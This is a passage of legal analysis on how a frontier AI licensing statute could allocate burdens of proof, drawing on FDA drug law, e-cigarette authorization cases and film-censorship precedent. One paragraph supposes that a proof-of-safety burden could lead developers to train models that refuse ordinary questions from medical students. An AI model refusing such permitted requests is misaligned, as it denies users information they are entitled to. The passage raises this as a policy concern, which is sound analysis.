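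To prove effectiveness, a company must present "substantial evidence," an unusual standard that Congress defined as adequate and well-controlled investigations from which qualified experts "could fairly and responsibly" conclude that the drug works. The company does not have to show that most experts would agree, but its evidence must come from such investigations. FDA's early regulations called for a written plan, a comparison with a control group and steps to limit bias, and they excluded isolated case reports. The Supreme Court later explained that Congress had distrusted doctors' impressions of a drug, however sincere.

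Like the drug statute, an AI statute could combine a strict rule on evidence with a lenient standard of proof. It could accept only tests that outside evaluators had run under a protocol fixed in advance, and then require only that competent evaluators could fairly conclude from those tests that the model was safe.

### After FDA has approved the drug

To withdraw approval of a drug already on the market, FDA must give the company notice and an opportunity for a hearing, and make one of several findings listed in section 355(e). On safety, it can find that experience or scientific data "show" the drug is unsafe, or that new evidence, taken together with the old, means the drug is no longer shown to be safe.

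| State of the evidence | First application | Approved drug |
|---|---|---|
| The data show that the drug is unsafe | FDA refuses approval | FDA withdraws approval |
| New evidence raises doubts that the company's tests do not resolve | FDA refuses approval | FDA withdraws approval |
| FDA has no new evidence, but now thinks the original tests were too weak to show safety | FDA refuses approval | The company keeps its approval |

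Having a license helps most in the last row. FDA can't withdraw approval on safety grounds merely because a new official reads the old file more skeptically. In *Hess & Clark v. FDA* (1974), which concerned similar wording for animal drugs, the D.C. Circuit held that FDA must present the new evidence before the company has to show that the drug is safe. FDA therefore has the initial burden of production, but the company can still bear the burden of persuasion.

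This protection would be weaker for an AI model. Under section 355(e), tests by new methods count as new evidence, and researchers constantly find new ways around models' safeguards. An AI agency that wanted to reopen a license would seldom have to wait long for a test developed after it granted the license.

If a drug poses an "imminent hazard" to public health, the Secretary of Health and Human Services can suspend its approval immediately and hold an expedited hearing afterwards. Only the Secretary, or the acting Secretary in the Secretary's absence, can make that decision. An AI statute with the same limit would prevent a mid-level official from immediately shutting down a licensed model.

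### How FDA can refuse a hearing

The 1962 amendments also applied to drugs already on sale. Congress treated them as approved but gave their makers two years to gather evidence that they worked. FDA had panels of outside experts review about 16,500 claims for some 4,000 drugs. The panels found that 70% of the claims lacked substantial evidence, and only 434 drugs proved effective for every use their makers claimed.

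Hynson, Westcott & Dunning made one of the doubtful drugs, Lutrexin, which it recommended for premature labor and threatened miscarriage. The company sent the experts a list of publications, an unpublished study and a sample testimonial letter to support the drug. The experts were not persuaded, and neither was FDA when the company sent more. By then FDA had adopted a rule that it would hold a hearing only for companies with at least some evidence from well-controlled studies. It withdrew Lutrexin's approval without a hearing, although section 355(e) provides for an "opportunity for hearing".

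The U.S. Supreme Court upheld the rule in *Weinberger v. Hynson, Wescott & Dunning, Inc.* (1973). FDA's regulations had turned the statute's general standard into specific requirements, so a hearing would serve no purpose for a company with no evidence that met them. The Court also thought that FDA could never work through thousands of drugs if it had to hold a hearing on each. Lawyers call this procedure summary judgment, meaning a decision without a hearing because there is no real dispute of fact.

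The company still won its case, because a majority of the justices thought it had submitted enough evidence about Lutrexin to deserve a hearing. In a companion case, USV Pharmaceutical had offered no adequate and well-controlled studies of its products, and FDA had withdrawn the products' approvals. So under *Hynson*, an applicant earns a hearing by filing evidence that could support approval.

*Hynson* concerned drugs that FDA had already let onto the market. The D.C. Circuit extended *Hynson* to applications in *Vanda Pharmaceuticals, Inc. v. United States Food and Drug Administration* (2025). Vanda sold tasimelteon for a rare sleep disorder and in 2018 asked FDA to approve it for jet lag. Vanda was in much the same position as a licensed AI developer seeking approval for its next model.

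FDA first sent Vanda a "complete response letter", which explains an application's defects and suggests how to fix them. A company can then revise its application, withdraw it or ask for the opportunity for a hearing. Vanda met with officials, lost two internal appeals, and asked for the opportunity in 2022. FDA then published a notice of opportunity for a hearing, which only entitled Vanda to argue that it should have one. FDA's regulations require a "genuine and substantial issue of fact" for a hearing. In February 2024 the agency decided there was none and refused both the hearing and the application.

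The main dispute was whether Vanda had measured the right thing. FDA defined jet lag as both disturbed sleep and poor functioning the next day. In its trials, Vanda had asked people to rate how sleepy or alert they felt, and FDA said that feeling alert does not prove that someone functions well. Vanda submitted statements from experts who cited other studies and explained why the two are related.

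The court held that FDA does not have to hold a hearing on every application it plans to refuse, but must hold one if experts genuinely disagree about a fact that could change the result. FDA had dismissed Vanda's experts without finding a conclusive flaw in their evidence. The court therefore found that the statute entitled Vanda to a hearing, though it did not say that Vanda's experts were right.

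*Vanda* suggests that courts defer more readily to an agency's refusal of a hearing when the applicant has failed a precise rule than when it has failed a general standard. If an AI agency's regulations required at least 500 attempts to get past a model's safeguards and a developer reported 50, the agency could probably refuse the license without a hearing. If the rule required only "adequate" testing and the developer's experts explained why 50 attempts were enough, *Vanda* would support a hearing.

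Vanda lost two other arguments that matter to developers. The D.C. Circuit let FDA require proof that the drug treats both symptoms, so an agency with a reasonable definition of the problem can decide what the applicant must prove. The court also let FDA ignore Vanda's fallback request for approval to treat only the insomnia that comes with jet lag, because Vanda made it after receiving the complete response letter. A developer that would settle for a license to serve a few vetted customers should ask for it in its first application.

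Winning in court did not get Vanda a hearing quickly. FDA reviewed the application again and refused it in January 2026. According to the company's account in Fierce Pharma's *Vanda's shares drop after 2nd FDA rejection for Hetlioz*, FDA now accepted that the trials had shown a benefit but thought their conditions were too different from real air travel. In March, FDA agreed to a formal hearing, as Fierce Pharma's *FDA answers Vanda's yearslong call for public hearing* reported. RAPS's newsletter *This Week at FDA* reported in June that the hearing would take place in July, about eight years after Vanda applied.

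Such hearings are extremely rare. Vanda's chief executive said in 2025 that FDA had denied every request for a hearing on a new drug's approval for at least ten years, according to Pharmaceutical Executive's *Court Overturns FDA Decision*. Arnold & Porter's *The Demise of FDA’s Administrative Summary Judgment Standard* (2025) predicts that the ruling could lead many more companies to challenge such denials. Before the ruling, the right to a hearing that Congress gave drug applicants in 1938 and kept in 1962 had little practical effect, and a similar right for AI developers could have as little.

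### Why the applicant is usually the "proponent"

Section 355 specifies what happens if the evidence falls short. Many licensing statutes don't, so formal hearings under them follow the default rule in section 556(d) of the APA, which puts the burden of proof on the "proponent" of an order.

Two New York bar committees complained in 1945 that this wording was confusing. In a hearing on a license application, they wrote, the applicant seems to be the proponent of an order granting it, and the agency the proponent of an order denying it. On that reading, nobody would know who had the burden until the case was over.

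The burden of proof usually falls on whoever wants to change the existing legal position. An applicant may not carry on the activity without a license, and that remains true if the agency does nothing, so the applicant bears the burden. When the agency wants to revoke a license, it is the one seeking a change, and the burden shifts to it.

Congress's committee reports on the APA also complicated the question, because they described opponents of a license as having a burden too. Justice Souter relied on those reports in his *Greenwich Collieries* dissent to argue that section 556(d) assigned only the burden of production. The U.S. Supreme Court majority answered that both burdens can operate in the same case, so an agency may have to rebut a credible application while the applicant keeps the burden of persuasion.

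*Greenwich Collieries* also limits what an AI agency could do by regulation. The Labor Department's view would have let each agency choose who has the burden of persuasion, and the Court objected because Congress had passed the APA partly to make procedures uniform. Only Congress, not the agency, could therefore provide that, in a formal hearing, developers win when the evidence is evenly balanced or the staff must prove danger.

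Congress can also help an applicant without moving the burden. The benefits statutes in *Greenwich Collieries* contained presumptions in favor of claimants, because Congress knew their claims would be hard to prove. For example, the Labor Department presumed that a miner with black lung disease and at least ten years in the mines had gotten it from mining, unless someone showed otherwise. An AI statute could presume that a model is safe if it is no more capable than one the agency has already licensed. A newcomer would benefit most, since it could rely on a competitor's license.

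The preponderance standard also comes from section 556(d). In *Steadman*, the Supreme Court derived it from the requirement that an order be "in accordance with" the evidence, read together with the House committee report. Congress can depart from that standard by statute. According to *Hynson*, the drug statute's definition of substantial evidence replaced preponderance as the test of whether a drug works.

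### Other ways to assign the burden

The Communications Act, which governs broadcasting licenses, is much more explicit than the APA. If the Federal Communications Commission cannot find that a license would serve the public interest, section 309(e) requires a hearing and gives the applicant the burdens of production and persuasion. The Commission can assign both burdens differently on an issue that an opponent of the license raises. If the Commission wants to revoke a license, section 312(d) puts both burdens on the Commission.

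The Communications Act clearly puts the burden of proof on the applicant, but its "public interest" standard gives the applicant little idea of what it has to prove. Section 355(d) does not mention a burden of proof, but it specifies which gaps in the evidence will cause an application to be refused. An AI bill could both assign the burden and say which gaps in the evidence would lead to refusal. Listing the gaps would help a first-time applicant more, because such an applicant has no earlier license to show what satisfied the agency.

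Applicants have little chance of overturning such a choice under the Constitution. In *Lavine v. Milne* (1976), the Supreme Court upheld a New York law on welfare applications. The state assumed that anyone who applied within 75 days of quitting a job had quit in order to get welfare, unless the applicant supplied evidence to the contrary. The Court read this assumption as simply making applicants prove that they were eligible, and said that outside criminal law, which side has the burden of persuasion is normally "not an issue of federal constitutional moment".

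The applicants in *Lavine* needed the money to live on, and they had to prove something about their own motives, which is hard to do. A court is unlikely to be more protective of an AI company that must prove facts about its own product. The main exception would apply if releasing a model counts as speech.

### Whether anyone can prove a negative

Opponents of AI licensing can object that proving safety means proving a negative. Even after a developer runs a million tests without a dangerous result, someone may find one on the next attempt. Opponents can therefore argue that if the developer bears the burden of proof, the agency can refuse every license forever by asking for more tests.

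Drug companies face the same logical problem. Suppose 3,000 patients take a new drug and none has a fatal reaction. If the true risk were 1 in 1,000, the chance of seeing no deaths would be only about 5% (0.999 multiplied by itself 3,000 times), so the trial is good evidence that the risk is below 1 in 1,000. It does not prove that the drug never kills. To rule out a risk of one in a million with the same confidence, the company would need about three million patients.

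Congress made the problem manageable by requiring less than proof that a drug can never do harm. Section 355(d) concerns safety under the conditions of use on the label, so a company does not have to show that a sleeping pill is safe at many times the labeled dose. The company must use methods that are "reasonably applicable", which excludes tests that nobody knows how to run. It must also keep records and report on patients' experience after approval, because rare harms may appear only then. As the Supreme Court noted in *United States v. Rutherford* (1979), FDA generally considers a drug safe if its expected benefit justifies its risk, so a cancer drug that makes patients very ill can still meet the safety standard.

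Food additives have no medical benefit to weigh against the risk, so the standard is different. The food statute bars FDA from allowing an additive if the data fail "to establish" that the proposed use will be safe. FDA's regulations define safe as a "reasonable certainty in the minds of competent scientists" that the substance is not harmful in its intended use. They also state that nobody can establish with complete certainty that a substance is absolutely harmless.

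A company can meet this standard with a calculation. Suppose rats eat an additive every day and show no harm at 200 milligrams per kilogram of body weight. FDA ordinarily divides that dose by 100, because people may be more sensitive than rats and some people are more sensitive than others. That leaves 2 milligrams per kilogram, or 120 milligrams a day for someone who weighs 60 kilograms. If heavy consumers would eat 40 milligrams a day, the additive passes on this point. The factor of 100 is a convention, and a scientist could defend 50 or 200, but the company knows before it starts what result it needs.

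So the objection fails against a well-drafted statute but succeeds against one that requires a model to be "safe" and leaves the details to the agency. Courts might read such a statute less strictly. In a 1980 case about workplace benzene, four Supreme Court justices wrote that "safe" does not mean free of all risk. A developer would still be better off under a statute that lists the required tests and a passing score for each.

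The comparison with drugs is weaker, however, when users intend harm. A label limits what a drug company must prove because most patients follow it, and those who don't mostly harm themselves. Some users of an AI model will ignore its terms of use to harm others. A developer that keeps the model on its own servers can at least monitor users and block their access. If it publishes the weights, it can't enforce its terms, so an agency could reasonably ask it to prove that the model is safe even when someone tries to do harm with it.

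### If no applicant could meet the standard

Congress has sometimes written standards that allow no small risks. Food and color additive law bars substances found to cause cancer in people or animals. In the 1980s, FDA tried to approve two cosmetic dyes that had caused cancer in animals, because it estimated the lifetime cancer risk to people at no more than 1 in 9 million for one and 1 in 19 billion for the other. The D.C. Circuit held in *Public Citizen v. Young* (1987) that the statute allowed no exception for trivial risks. A ban on licensing any model that "could contribute to" a mass-casualty event might work the same way, since a clever enough expert could probably describe how any capable model could contribute to one.

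An applicant that can't afford the required proof gets little sympathy either. According to the appeals court in *Rutherford v. United States*, cancer patients who wanted Laetrile, a substance made from apricot pits, persuaded a trial judge that the drug application rules violated due process because people in their position could not carry out such expensive procedures. The FDA later found no adequate, well-controlled studies of Laetrile's safety or effectiveness. The Supreme Court held that the drug statute has no exception for terminally ill patients, and it did not decide the constitutional question. A start-up that could not pay for safety tests would have a less sympathetic case than those patients did.

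If no developer could meet the standard, the license requirement would amount to a ban. Developers could then argue that Congress would not have created an application process, with deadlines and hearings, if it wanted every application to fail. *FDA v. Brown & Williamson* (2000) gives them some support. FDA had claimed authority over cigarettes, but it had found them so dangerous that the drug and device laws would have required it to ban them. The Supreme Court concluded that Congress had not intended a ban and therefore had not given FDA authority over cigarettes. But the Court relied on decades of other laws in which Congress had assumed cigarettes would stay on sale, and no such history exists for frontier AI.

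The developers' argument would be stronger if the impossible requirement came from the agency. Suppose the statute, like section 355(d), required tests by "all methods reasonably applicable", and the agency demanded a mathematical proof that the model would never assist an attack. If no one could produce such a proof, it would not be a reasonably applicable method, and a court could strike down the demand without ruling on the model's safety.

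If Congress itself clearly set the impossible standard, due process would probably not stop it, because courts uphold ordinary business regulation that has any rational basis. People who think it is too soon for anyone to release a more powerful model might welcome that result. An open ban with a fixed expiration date would achieve the same thing, spare developers the cost of hopeless applications, and require Congress to vote again to extend it.

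## E-cigarettes: existing businesses that must apply for the first time

An AI developer whose models are already on sale when a license law takes effect may have to prove them safe while customers are using them. E-cigarette companies have been in this position since 2016, when FDA required them to apply for permission to continue their previously lawful businesses. FDA has since refused more than a million of their flavored products.

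### How products on sale became "new"

The Family Smoking Prevention and Tobacco Control Act of 2009 gave FDA authority over cigarettes, roll-your-own tobacco and smokeless tobacco, and let the agency "deem" other products to be covered. FDA did this for e-cigarettes in a 2016 rule, as Judge Wilson recounts in *VDX Distro, Incorporated v. United States Food & Drug Administration* (5th Cir. 2026). The Act requires authorization for any "new tobacco product", meaning one that was not on the US market on February 15, 2007. A company could therefore have sold an e-cigarette for years and still need authorization for it as a new product.

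From August 2016, selling an e-cigarette without authorization was illegal. FDA announced that for two to three years it would not act against products already on the market. According to a complaint that Altria (2026), a tobacco company, filed against the agency, FDA offered further relief in 2017, which a federal court struck down in 2019. The companies ultimately had until September 2020 to apply. Until then they could keep selling in practice, but the sales were still illegal.

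### The public health test

Under 21 U.S.C. 387j, *Application for review of certain tobacco products*, FDA "shall deny" an application if there is "a lack of a showing" that allowing the product on the market would be "appropriate for the protection of the public health". FDA must consider the whole population, including how likely existing users are to quit and nonusers are to start.

The applicant has the burden of proof, as a drug company does, but it must prove something about how other people will behave. A flavored liquid may be much less harmful than a cigarette and still fail the test because it attracts teenagers who would never have smoked. A similar AI statute would require a developer to show how releasing its model would affect society, which laboratory tests could show only in part.

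Companies applied for more than six million products, and FDA had authorized 45 of them, about one in 130,000, by May 2026, according to the Fifth Circuit's *NicQuid, L.L.C. v. Food & Drug Administration* (2026). This rate overstates the difficulty for a careful applicant, because many applications were incomplete. But FDA had denied applications for more than 1.2 million flavored products and authorized only a handful of flavored products.

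FDA is supposed to decide within 180 days. Altria alleges that FDA has never met this deadline, even for the products that the Act covered from the start. As with new drugs, a product is not automatically authorized if FDA misses the deadline.

### Refusing an application and withdrawing an authorization

The Act treats a company far better once FDA has authorized its product.

| | Refusing a first application | Withdrawing an authorization |
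|---|---|---|
| Public health ground | The applicant has not shown that sale would be appropriate | FDA finds that continued sale is "no longer" appropriate |
| If neither side has good evidence | FDA refuses the application | The company probably keeps its authorization |
| Hearing required by section 387j | None | Notice and an opportunity for an informal hearing |
| Time to go to a federal appeals court | 30 days | 30 days |

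The first column applies to a company that was selling e-cigarettes before 2016, although a refusal can hurt it as much as a withdrawal would. Even in an emergency, FDA must offer an informal hearing before it suspends an authorized product. It must also find a reasonable probability of serious harm beyond what tobacco products on the market ordinarily cause.

When FDA refuses an application, it must give its reasons and, as far as practicable, explain what would fix the application. Because this explanation comes with the refusal, the company can use it to apply again but not to save the first application. The company has no right to sell the product in the meantime.

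### *Wages and White Lion*

Triton Distribution and Vapetasia made flavored liquids for e-cigarettes. Before they applied, FDA had published guidance suggesting that applicants would probably not need new long-term studies. FDA had also called applicants' marketing plans, which covered how they would keep the products away from minors, "critical".

In 2021 FDA denied more than a million applications for flavored products, including those from Triton and Vapetasia, according to the National Law Review's *FDA v. Wages and White Lion Investments* (2025). FDA wanted a randomized trial, a study that followed users over time, or other strong evidence that a flavored product helped adult smokers more than a tobacco-flavored one did. Carlton Fields' *FDA v. Wages and White Lion Investments* reports that FDA skipped reading the two companies' marketing plans for the sake of efficiency.

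A hypothetical example shows why the comparison mattered. Suppose a tobacco-flavored liquid leads 1,000 smokers to quit and 100 teenagers to start, while a mango version leads 1,050 smokers to quit and 600 teenagers to start. Mango looks beneficial compared with selling nothing, but if smokers can already buy the tobacco version, mango adds only 50 people who quit and 500 teenagers who start. A company that had studied only its mango liquid could not show how it compared with the tobacco version, however good its study was.

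The companies complained that FDA had told them what evidence to file and then refused them for lacking something else. The full Fifth Circuit agreed by ten votes to six in January 2024. The court accused FDA of sending manufacturers "on a wild goose chase" (*Wages and White Lion Investments, L.L.C. v. Food & Drug Administration*, FindLaw). It also rejected FDA's argument that ignoring the marketing plans was harmless because the agency would refuse the applications anyway.

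The Supreme Court unanimously set this ruling aside in *FDA v. Wages and White Lion Investments* (2025). An agency that changes its position must acknowledge the change, explain it, and consider whether people had reasonably relied on the old position. Justice Samuel Alito wrote that FDA's refusals were consistent enough with its guidance, in which the agency had mostly used conditional language and never promised that any particular kind of evidence would be sufficient. The demand for a comparison also followed from the statute, because deciding whether a product is appropriate for public health is, in Alito's words, an "inherently comparative judgment".

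The companies had also pointed to a 2020 policy in which FDA prioritized enforcement against flavored cartridges, which they did not make. Alito answered that a belief about how an agency will use its enforcement discretion is not a "serious reliance interest" (quoted in Gibson Dunn's *Supreme Court Upholds FDA's Denial Of Marketing Authorization For Flavored E-Cigarettes*, 2025).

The Court held that the Fifth Circuit had used the wrong test to decide whether it was harmless for FDA to ignore the marketing plans, and sent that issue back. FDA had refused other companies after reading very similar plans, according to WLF's *FDA v. Wages and White Lion Investments, L.L.C* (2025), a notice from a legal group that supported the manufacturers. If the plans were the same, reading two more would probably not have changed FDA's decisions. In June 2025 the companies asked the full Fifth Circuit to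 hear this issue and to decide whether FDA should have announced its evidence requirement in a formal rule (Mealey's, 2025).

### Learning too late what to prove

An AI agency could easily put a developer in the same position. Suppose the agency says in its guidance that tests by outside evaluators "will generally not be necessary", so the developer spends six months on thorough internal tests. The agency then refuses the license because no outsider tested the model. Under *Wages*, an argument that the agency had changed its position would probably fail, because "generally" leaves room for exceptions. The argument would be stronger if the agency had said it "will accept" internal tests.

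The lack of a hearing makes this worse. Vanda could at least use its experts' disagreement with FDA to win a hearing on its jet lag drug, but the Tobacco Control Act gave Triton no such opportunity. An applicant in Triton's position has to guess every objection and answer it in the application. A statute could fix much of this with little added burden by requiring the agency to send the developer a list of defects before refusing the application, and to allow a few months to correct them.

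An applicant is also unlikely to win by arguing that the test is too vague. VDX Distro, another e-cigarette company, made that due process argument, and Wilson rejected it in June 2026. He reasoned that the public health test does not itself prohibit anything, while the Act prohibits unauthorized sales, which a company can easily obey by not selling. A court could apply the same reasoning to a developer that did not know what "reasonably safe" meant, since the developer could comply by keeping its model off the market. This reasoning is logical but less convincing for a business that must close to comply.

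NicQuid, a manufacturer of nicotine liquids, had more success with a different argument. It applied in 2020 for products that included a menthol liquid. At the time, FDA's guidance treated menthol separately from sweet flavors, partly because many adult smokers use menthol cigarettes. In October 2022, FDA explained in two internal memos that menthol products should meet the same evidence requirement as other flavors. It refused NicQuid's application in May 2024 because the application lacked that evidence.

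The Fifth Circuit set the refusal aside in August 2026. It held that the requirement was a binding rule, which the APA required FDA to publish in draft and open to public comment. FDA had argued that it was developing its standards case by case, as agencies generally may. The court found it implausible that more than a million separate cases had led to the same answer. It sent NicQuid's application back to FDA without ordering the agency to grant it.

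Nine days earlier, the Ninth Circuit had reached the opposite conclusion about the same requirement in *Drip More LLC v. FDA*. According to Tobacco Law Blog's *Fifth Circuit Finds FDA's Flavored ENDS PMTA Standard Requires Notice-and-Comment Rulemaking* (2026), FDA will probably appeal its loss. Even if the Fifth Circuit's view prevails, it may help AI developers less than vape companies. An AI agency with ten applications a year could more plausibly say it was still developing its standards case by case. A developer would need something like the 2022 memos to show that the agency had already decided on its standards.

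### Whether an existing business has a protected interest

None of the rulings for or against these companies depended on whether they had a property interest in staying in business. Under section 387j, FDA "shall" authorize a product if no ground for refusal applies, but the public health test may give FDA too much discretion for that wording to create an entitlement. An incumbent would therefore want to base its property interest claim on its existing business.

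*NicQuid* contains the best recent quotation for an incumbent. The Fifth Circuit wrote that many applicants "already exercise property rights in the e-cigarette business" and referred to their "extant and vested commercial interests", citing both *Roth* and *Mathews*. But the court decided the case under the APA, so it did not need these remarks to reach its result, and it did not identify any law that gave the companies a right to keep selling. It also worried about the property rights of future applicants, some of whom might have no business yet.

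The Supreme Court decided a closer case in *Dent v. West Virginia* (1889). Frank Dent had practiced medicine for about five years when West Virginia began to require a certificate. The state board refused him one because it did not consider his medical college reputable, and a court convicted him of practicing without one. The Supreme Court wrote that the right to continue in an occupation is often very valuable and that the state cannot take it away arbitrarily. It still upheld the conviction, because the state could require every doctor to show he was qualified.

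*Dent* supports protecting people already in business from arbitrary treatment, but not exempting them from new requirements. However, Dent was a person with a profession, and a court might be less protective of a company with a product. The *Ralls* wind farm case helps extend the argument to companies, because the D.C. Circuit protected a company that already owned its projects.

The agency's best reply is that a refusal takes nothing away from the company and only declines to give it something new. Any right to sell without a license ended when the license law took effect, and due process does not entitle each business to a hearing on a general law. If the company was still operating, it was operating illegally. In a Federal Register notice, FDA (2026) still describes every new tobacco product on sale without authorization as "illegally marketed". *Wages* supports this reply, since a company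 can hardly claim an agency's restraint as property if it cannot reasonably rely on that restraint. But the Court was discussing when an agency may change its position, not what the Due Process Clause protects.

The agency's argument is stronger for companies that entered the market after August 2016. They never had a right to sell e-cigarettes, only a good chance that FDA would not enforce the law against them. A company that was selling before then has a better claim, because its business was lawful until the government changed the rules. A court could reasonably hold that FDA must give such a company reasons and a chance to respond before an individual refusal closes its business. No Supreme Court decision requires that result, and a court could easily avoid it by treating the refusal as only a failure to grant something new.

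### Two developers on the day the law begins

Suppose a federal law requiring licenses for frontier AI takes effect on January 1, 2028. One developer has sold its model for a year and has 40 million users. A newcomer has finished an equally capable model but has not released it. Under the law, the agency "may issue" a license if it finds that doing so is in the public interest. Both companies apply, and the agency refuses both without a hearing because their applications lack the same test.

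The newcomer has no property interest under a "may issue" clause, but the incumbent can at least argue that it is losing a lawful business. If a court accepts that, the incumbent's large and immediate losses will also count in its favor under *Mathews*. The incumbent could probably ask for the agency's reasons and a chance to respond in writing, which might be enough to show that it had in fact run the test.

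But the incumbent's argument depends on what happened on January 1. If the law banned all unlicensed models on that date, the company had to shut down before the agency reviewed its application, so Congress, not the agency, closed the business. If the agency promised not to enforce the ban for a while, the company has been selling illegally and has the same problem as the e-cigarette companies.

### Writing a transition clause

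Congress can avoid this argument by stating what existing businesses may do while they wait. It has done so twice in the tobacco law, with very different results.

In 2009 Congress protected products that reached the market between February 15, 2007 and March 2011. If the manufacturer filed a report within that period claiming that its product was substantially equivalent to an older one, it could keep selling the product without authorization unless FDA decided otherwise. The product could therefore stay on the market legally while FDA delayed its decision.

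In March 2022 Congress extended the Act to products containing nicotine that does not come from tobacco, such as synthetic nicotine. From the effective date, manufacturers had 30 days to apply and could keep selling for 90 days. After that, sales were illegal even if an application was still pending. FDA had 180 days to rule on an application, so even if it ruled exactly on time, a manufacturer that applied on the first day would have had to stop selling for about three months, and one that applied on the last day for about four.

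| Transition rule | May the incumbent sell while it waits? | What happens if the agency is slow |
|---|---|---|
| None | No | The product stays off the market |
| Fixed period, as for synthetic nicotine in 2022 | Until the period ends | The company must stop selling |
| Until the agency decides, as in the 2009 clause | Yes | The company keeps selling legally |
| Agency promises not to enforce | Only in practice | The company keeps selling at its own risk |

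A lawsuit over e-cigarettes shows that the risk in the last row is real. In May 2026, FDA announced that it would generally not give priority to action against e-cigarettes and nicotine pouches with certain pending applications. Health groups sued two months later. *Campaign For Tobacco Free Kids v. FDA Complaint* (2026) argues that the policy unlawfully lets potentially thousands of products stay on sale without authorization. The maker of the Naked 100 brand has asked to join the case to defend the policy, because its products could be forced off the market without it (Law360). A developer that relied on an AI agency's promise could likewise have its model shut down because of a lawsuit in which no one accused it of wrongdoing.

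An AI statute could instead provide that "a developer that offered a model to the public before the date of enactment, and applies within 60 days, may continue to offer that model until the agency makes a final decision on the application". The statute would then give the developer a right to keep offering the model. If the agency tried to shut the model down early, the developer could claim a property interest without relying on *Dent* or *Ralls*.

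Under that wording, the agency could still argue that the developer's right lasts only "until" a final decision, so a refusal deprives it of nothing. In *Kraft*, the slot machine companies lost partly because their trial licenses had expired. Congress could solve this by requiring the agency to send an incumbent developer its proposed reasons and evidence, and consider a reply, before refusing the application. It could also let the agency suspend a model immediately in an emergency, with a prompt hearing afterwards.

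The clause would also need to specify what happens when the developer changes the model. Under the tobacco law, any modification to a product's design, components or ingredients makes it a new product. If an AI statute copied that rule, a developer that fixed a dangerous weakness in its safeguards could lose the right to keep selling the model, while one that left the weakness alone would not. Congress could exempt changes that only improve safety, though the developer and the agency might disagree about which changes qualify.

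Such a clause would let incumbents keep earning money while newcomers with equally safe models waited, so a slow agency would protect incumbents from competition. The 2009 clause also gave companies a reason to launch early, because it covered products launched up to 21 months after the Act passed. If an AI law did the same, developers might release models before they had finished testing them. A cutoff on the day the bill was introduced would remove most of that incentive, but it would exclude a developer that released its model lawfully while Congress was still debating.

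## Film licensing: when the First Amendment puts the burden on the government

Congress can ordinarily decide whether an applicant must prove its product safe or an agency must prove it dangerous. The main exception is speech. When Maryland required a license to show a film, the Supreme Court held that the state had to prove it could lawfully ban the film. An AI developer will want to argue that a license to train or release a model is also a license to speak. If courts agreed, Congress could not simply copy the drug laws, which make the company prove safety.

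### A film nobody objected to

In 1962 Ronald Freedman, who ran a theater in Baltimore, refused to submit *Revenge at Daybreak* to the Maryland State Board of Censors before showing it because he wanted a test case. The First Amendment Encyclopedia's *Freedman v. Maryland* describes the film as an unobjectionable French picture about the 1916 Irish revolution. The state admitted it would have licensed the film, but a court convicted Freedman for showing it without a license.

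Maryland's censors could reject a film that was obscene or that tended to corrupt morals or incite crime, and they had no deadline for deciding. If they rejected a film, the exhibitor could not show it until he had won in court. In the only reported case that gave the timing, the first court ruling took four months and the final ruling on appeal took six. The state's highest court had overruled the censors in every reported case.

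In *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), the U.S. Supreme Court threw out the conviction. Two justices would have banned film censorship altogether. The majority held that a state could require exhibitors to submit films in advance, but only with these safeguards:

- The censor must prove that the Constitution does not protect the film.
- Within a brief period fixed by law, the censor must either issue a license or go to court to stop the film.
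- Any ban before the court rules must last only for the shortest fixed period that allows a sound decision.
- The courts must give a final decision promptly.

Justice William Brennan reasoned that a censor, whose job is to censor, is likely to care less about free expression than a court would. He also thought an exhibitor might decide that one film was not worth a long lawsuit, which would make the censor's decision final in practice.

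An AI agency bound by *Freedman* could not permanently refuse a license on its own authority. It would have to sue the developer, and a judge would decide after hearing both sides. In ordinary review, by contrast, courts defer heavily to an agency's scientific predictions.

The agency would also have to work quickly. In 1968 the U.S. Supreme Court held that 50 to 57 days was too long for film censors to take before going to court. By comparison, the FDA has 180 days to consider a new drug. *Freedman* allows different time limits for different industries, and Brennan suggested that distributors could submit films well before opening night. A developer could also submit its model before the planned launch, but testing a frontier model takes much longer than watching a film.

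Freedman won without applying for a license. Under the Court's free speech cases, a person can challenge a licensing scheme even if officials would have granted the license on request. So a first-time applicant with a good free speech claim would not have to wait for a refusal or prove a property interest in a license.

### How the burden of proof deters speech

The rule about the burden came from a tax case, *Speiser v. Randall* (1958). California gave World War II veterans a property tax exemption, but in 1954 it began requiring them to swear that they did not advocate the violent overthrow of the government or support a foreign enemy in wartime. Lawrence Speiser, a lawyer, was one of several veterans who crossed out the oath and lost the exemption. He represented himself in the Supreme Court and won 7–1, according to the First Amendment Encyclopedia's *Speiser v. Randall*.

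The U.S. Supreme Court assumed that California could deny the exemption to people whose advocacy was criminal, but it objected to making each veteran prove that he was not one of them. Brennan wrote that because officials and courts sometimes get facts wrong, a man who must prove his words lawful will "steer far wider of the unlawful zone" than if the state had to prove them unlawful. He will therefore avoid some lawful speech.

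The same could happen with AI models. If a developer had to prove that its model gave no dangerous help with biology, it might train the model to refuse ordinary questions from medical students. A model that avoids a whole subject is easier to defend than one that has to separate safe questions from dangerous ones. Users would then lose access to information that Congress never meant to restrict.

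This worry applies even under the preponderance standard, where the burden of proof decides only ties. A tie can occur because neither side has much evidence, which could easily happen with a prediction about how millions of people will use a new model.

*Speiser* also contains the government's best answer. The Court distinguished earlier cases that upheld loyalty oaths for public employees, candidates for office and union officers, because those laws kept people out of positions they could misuse to endanger the public, and any effect on speech was indirect. An AI agency would argue that control of a frontier model is such a position, and that the agency wants to prevent attacks and has no interest in anyone's opinions.

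### A bar applicant who would not answer

The Supreme Court relied on that distinction three years later. Raphael Konigsberg had passed the California bar examination, but he refused to tell the bar committee whether he was or had been a member of the Communist Party. The committee rejected him, and in 1957 the Court overturned the rejection because the evidence did not support it. When the committee asked him again, he still refused to answer, and this time it rejected him for obstructing its investigation.

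In *Konigsberg v. State Bar* (1961), the U.S. Supreme Court upheld the second rejection by five votes to four. Justice John Marshall Harlan explained that a bar applicant must first supply enough evidence of good character, which the committee may then rebut. If the evidence is evenly balanced, the state may refuse admission. Konigsberg had not challenged this rule, so the Court approved it without hearing an argument against it.

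California also barred applicants who advocated violent overthrow of the government, an issue Harlan treated separately. The committee had taken on the burden of proving such advocacy, but Konigsberg had prevented it from trying to meet that burden. The Court left open whether a state could make the applicant prove that he did not advocate violent overthrow.

*Konigsberg* therefore suggests a way to divide the burden of proof in an AI statute. The statute could require the developer to prove that its executives are honest and its security is good, and require the agency to prove any claim about what the model communicates.

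The decision also makes it more practical to put the burden of proof on the government, because Harlan held that requiring an applicant to answer questions does not shift that burden. An AI agency could therefore demand the model, the developer's test results and its training records, and refuse a license to a developer that withheld them. Without that power, the agency would have to prove a model dangerous while the developer held most of the evidence.

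### Adult bookstores and park permits

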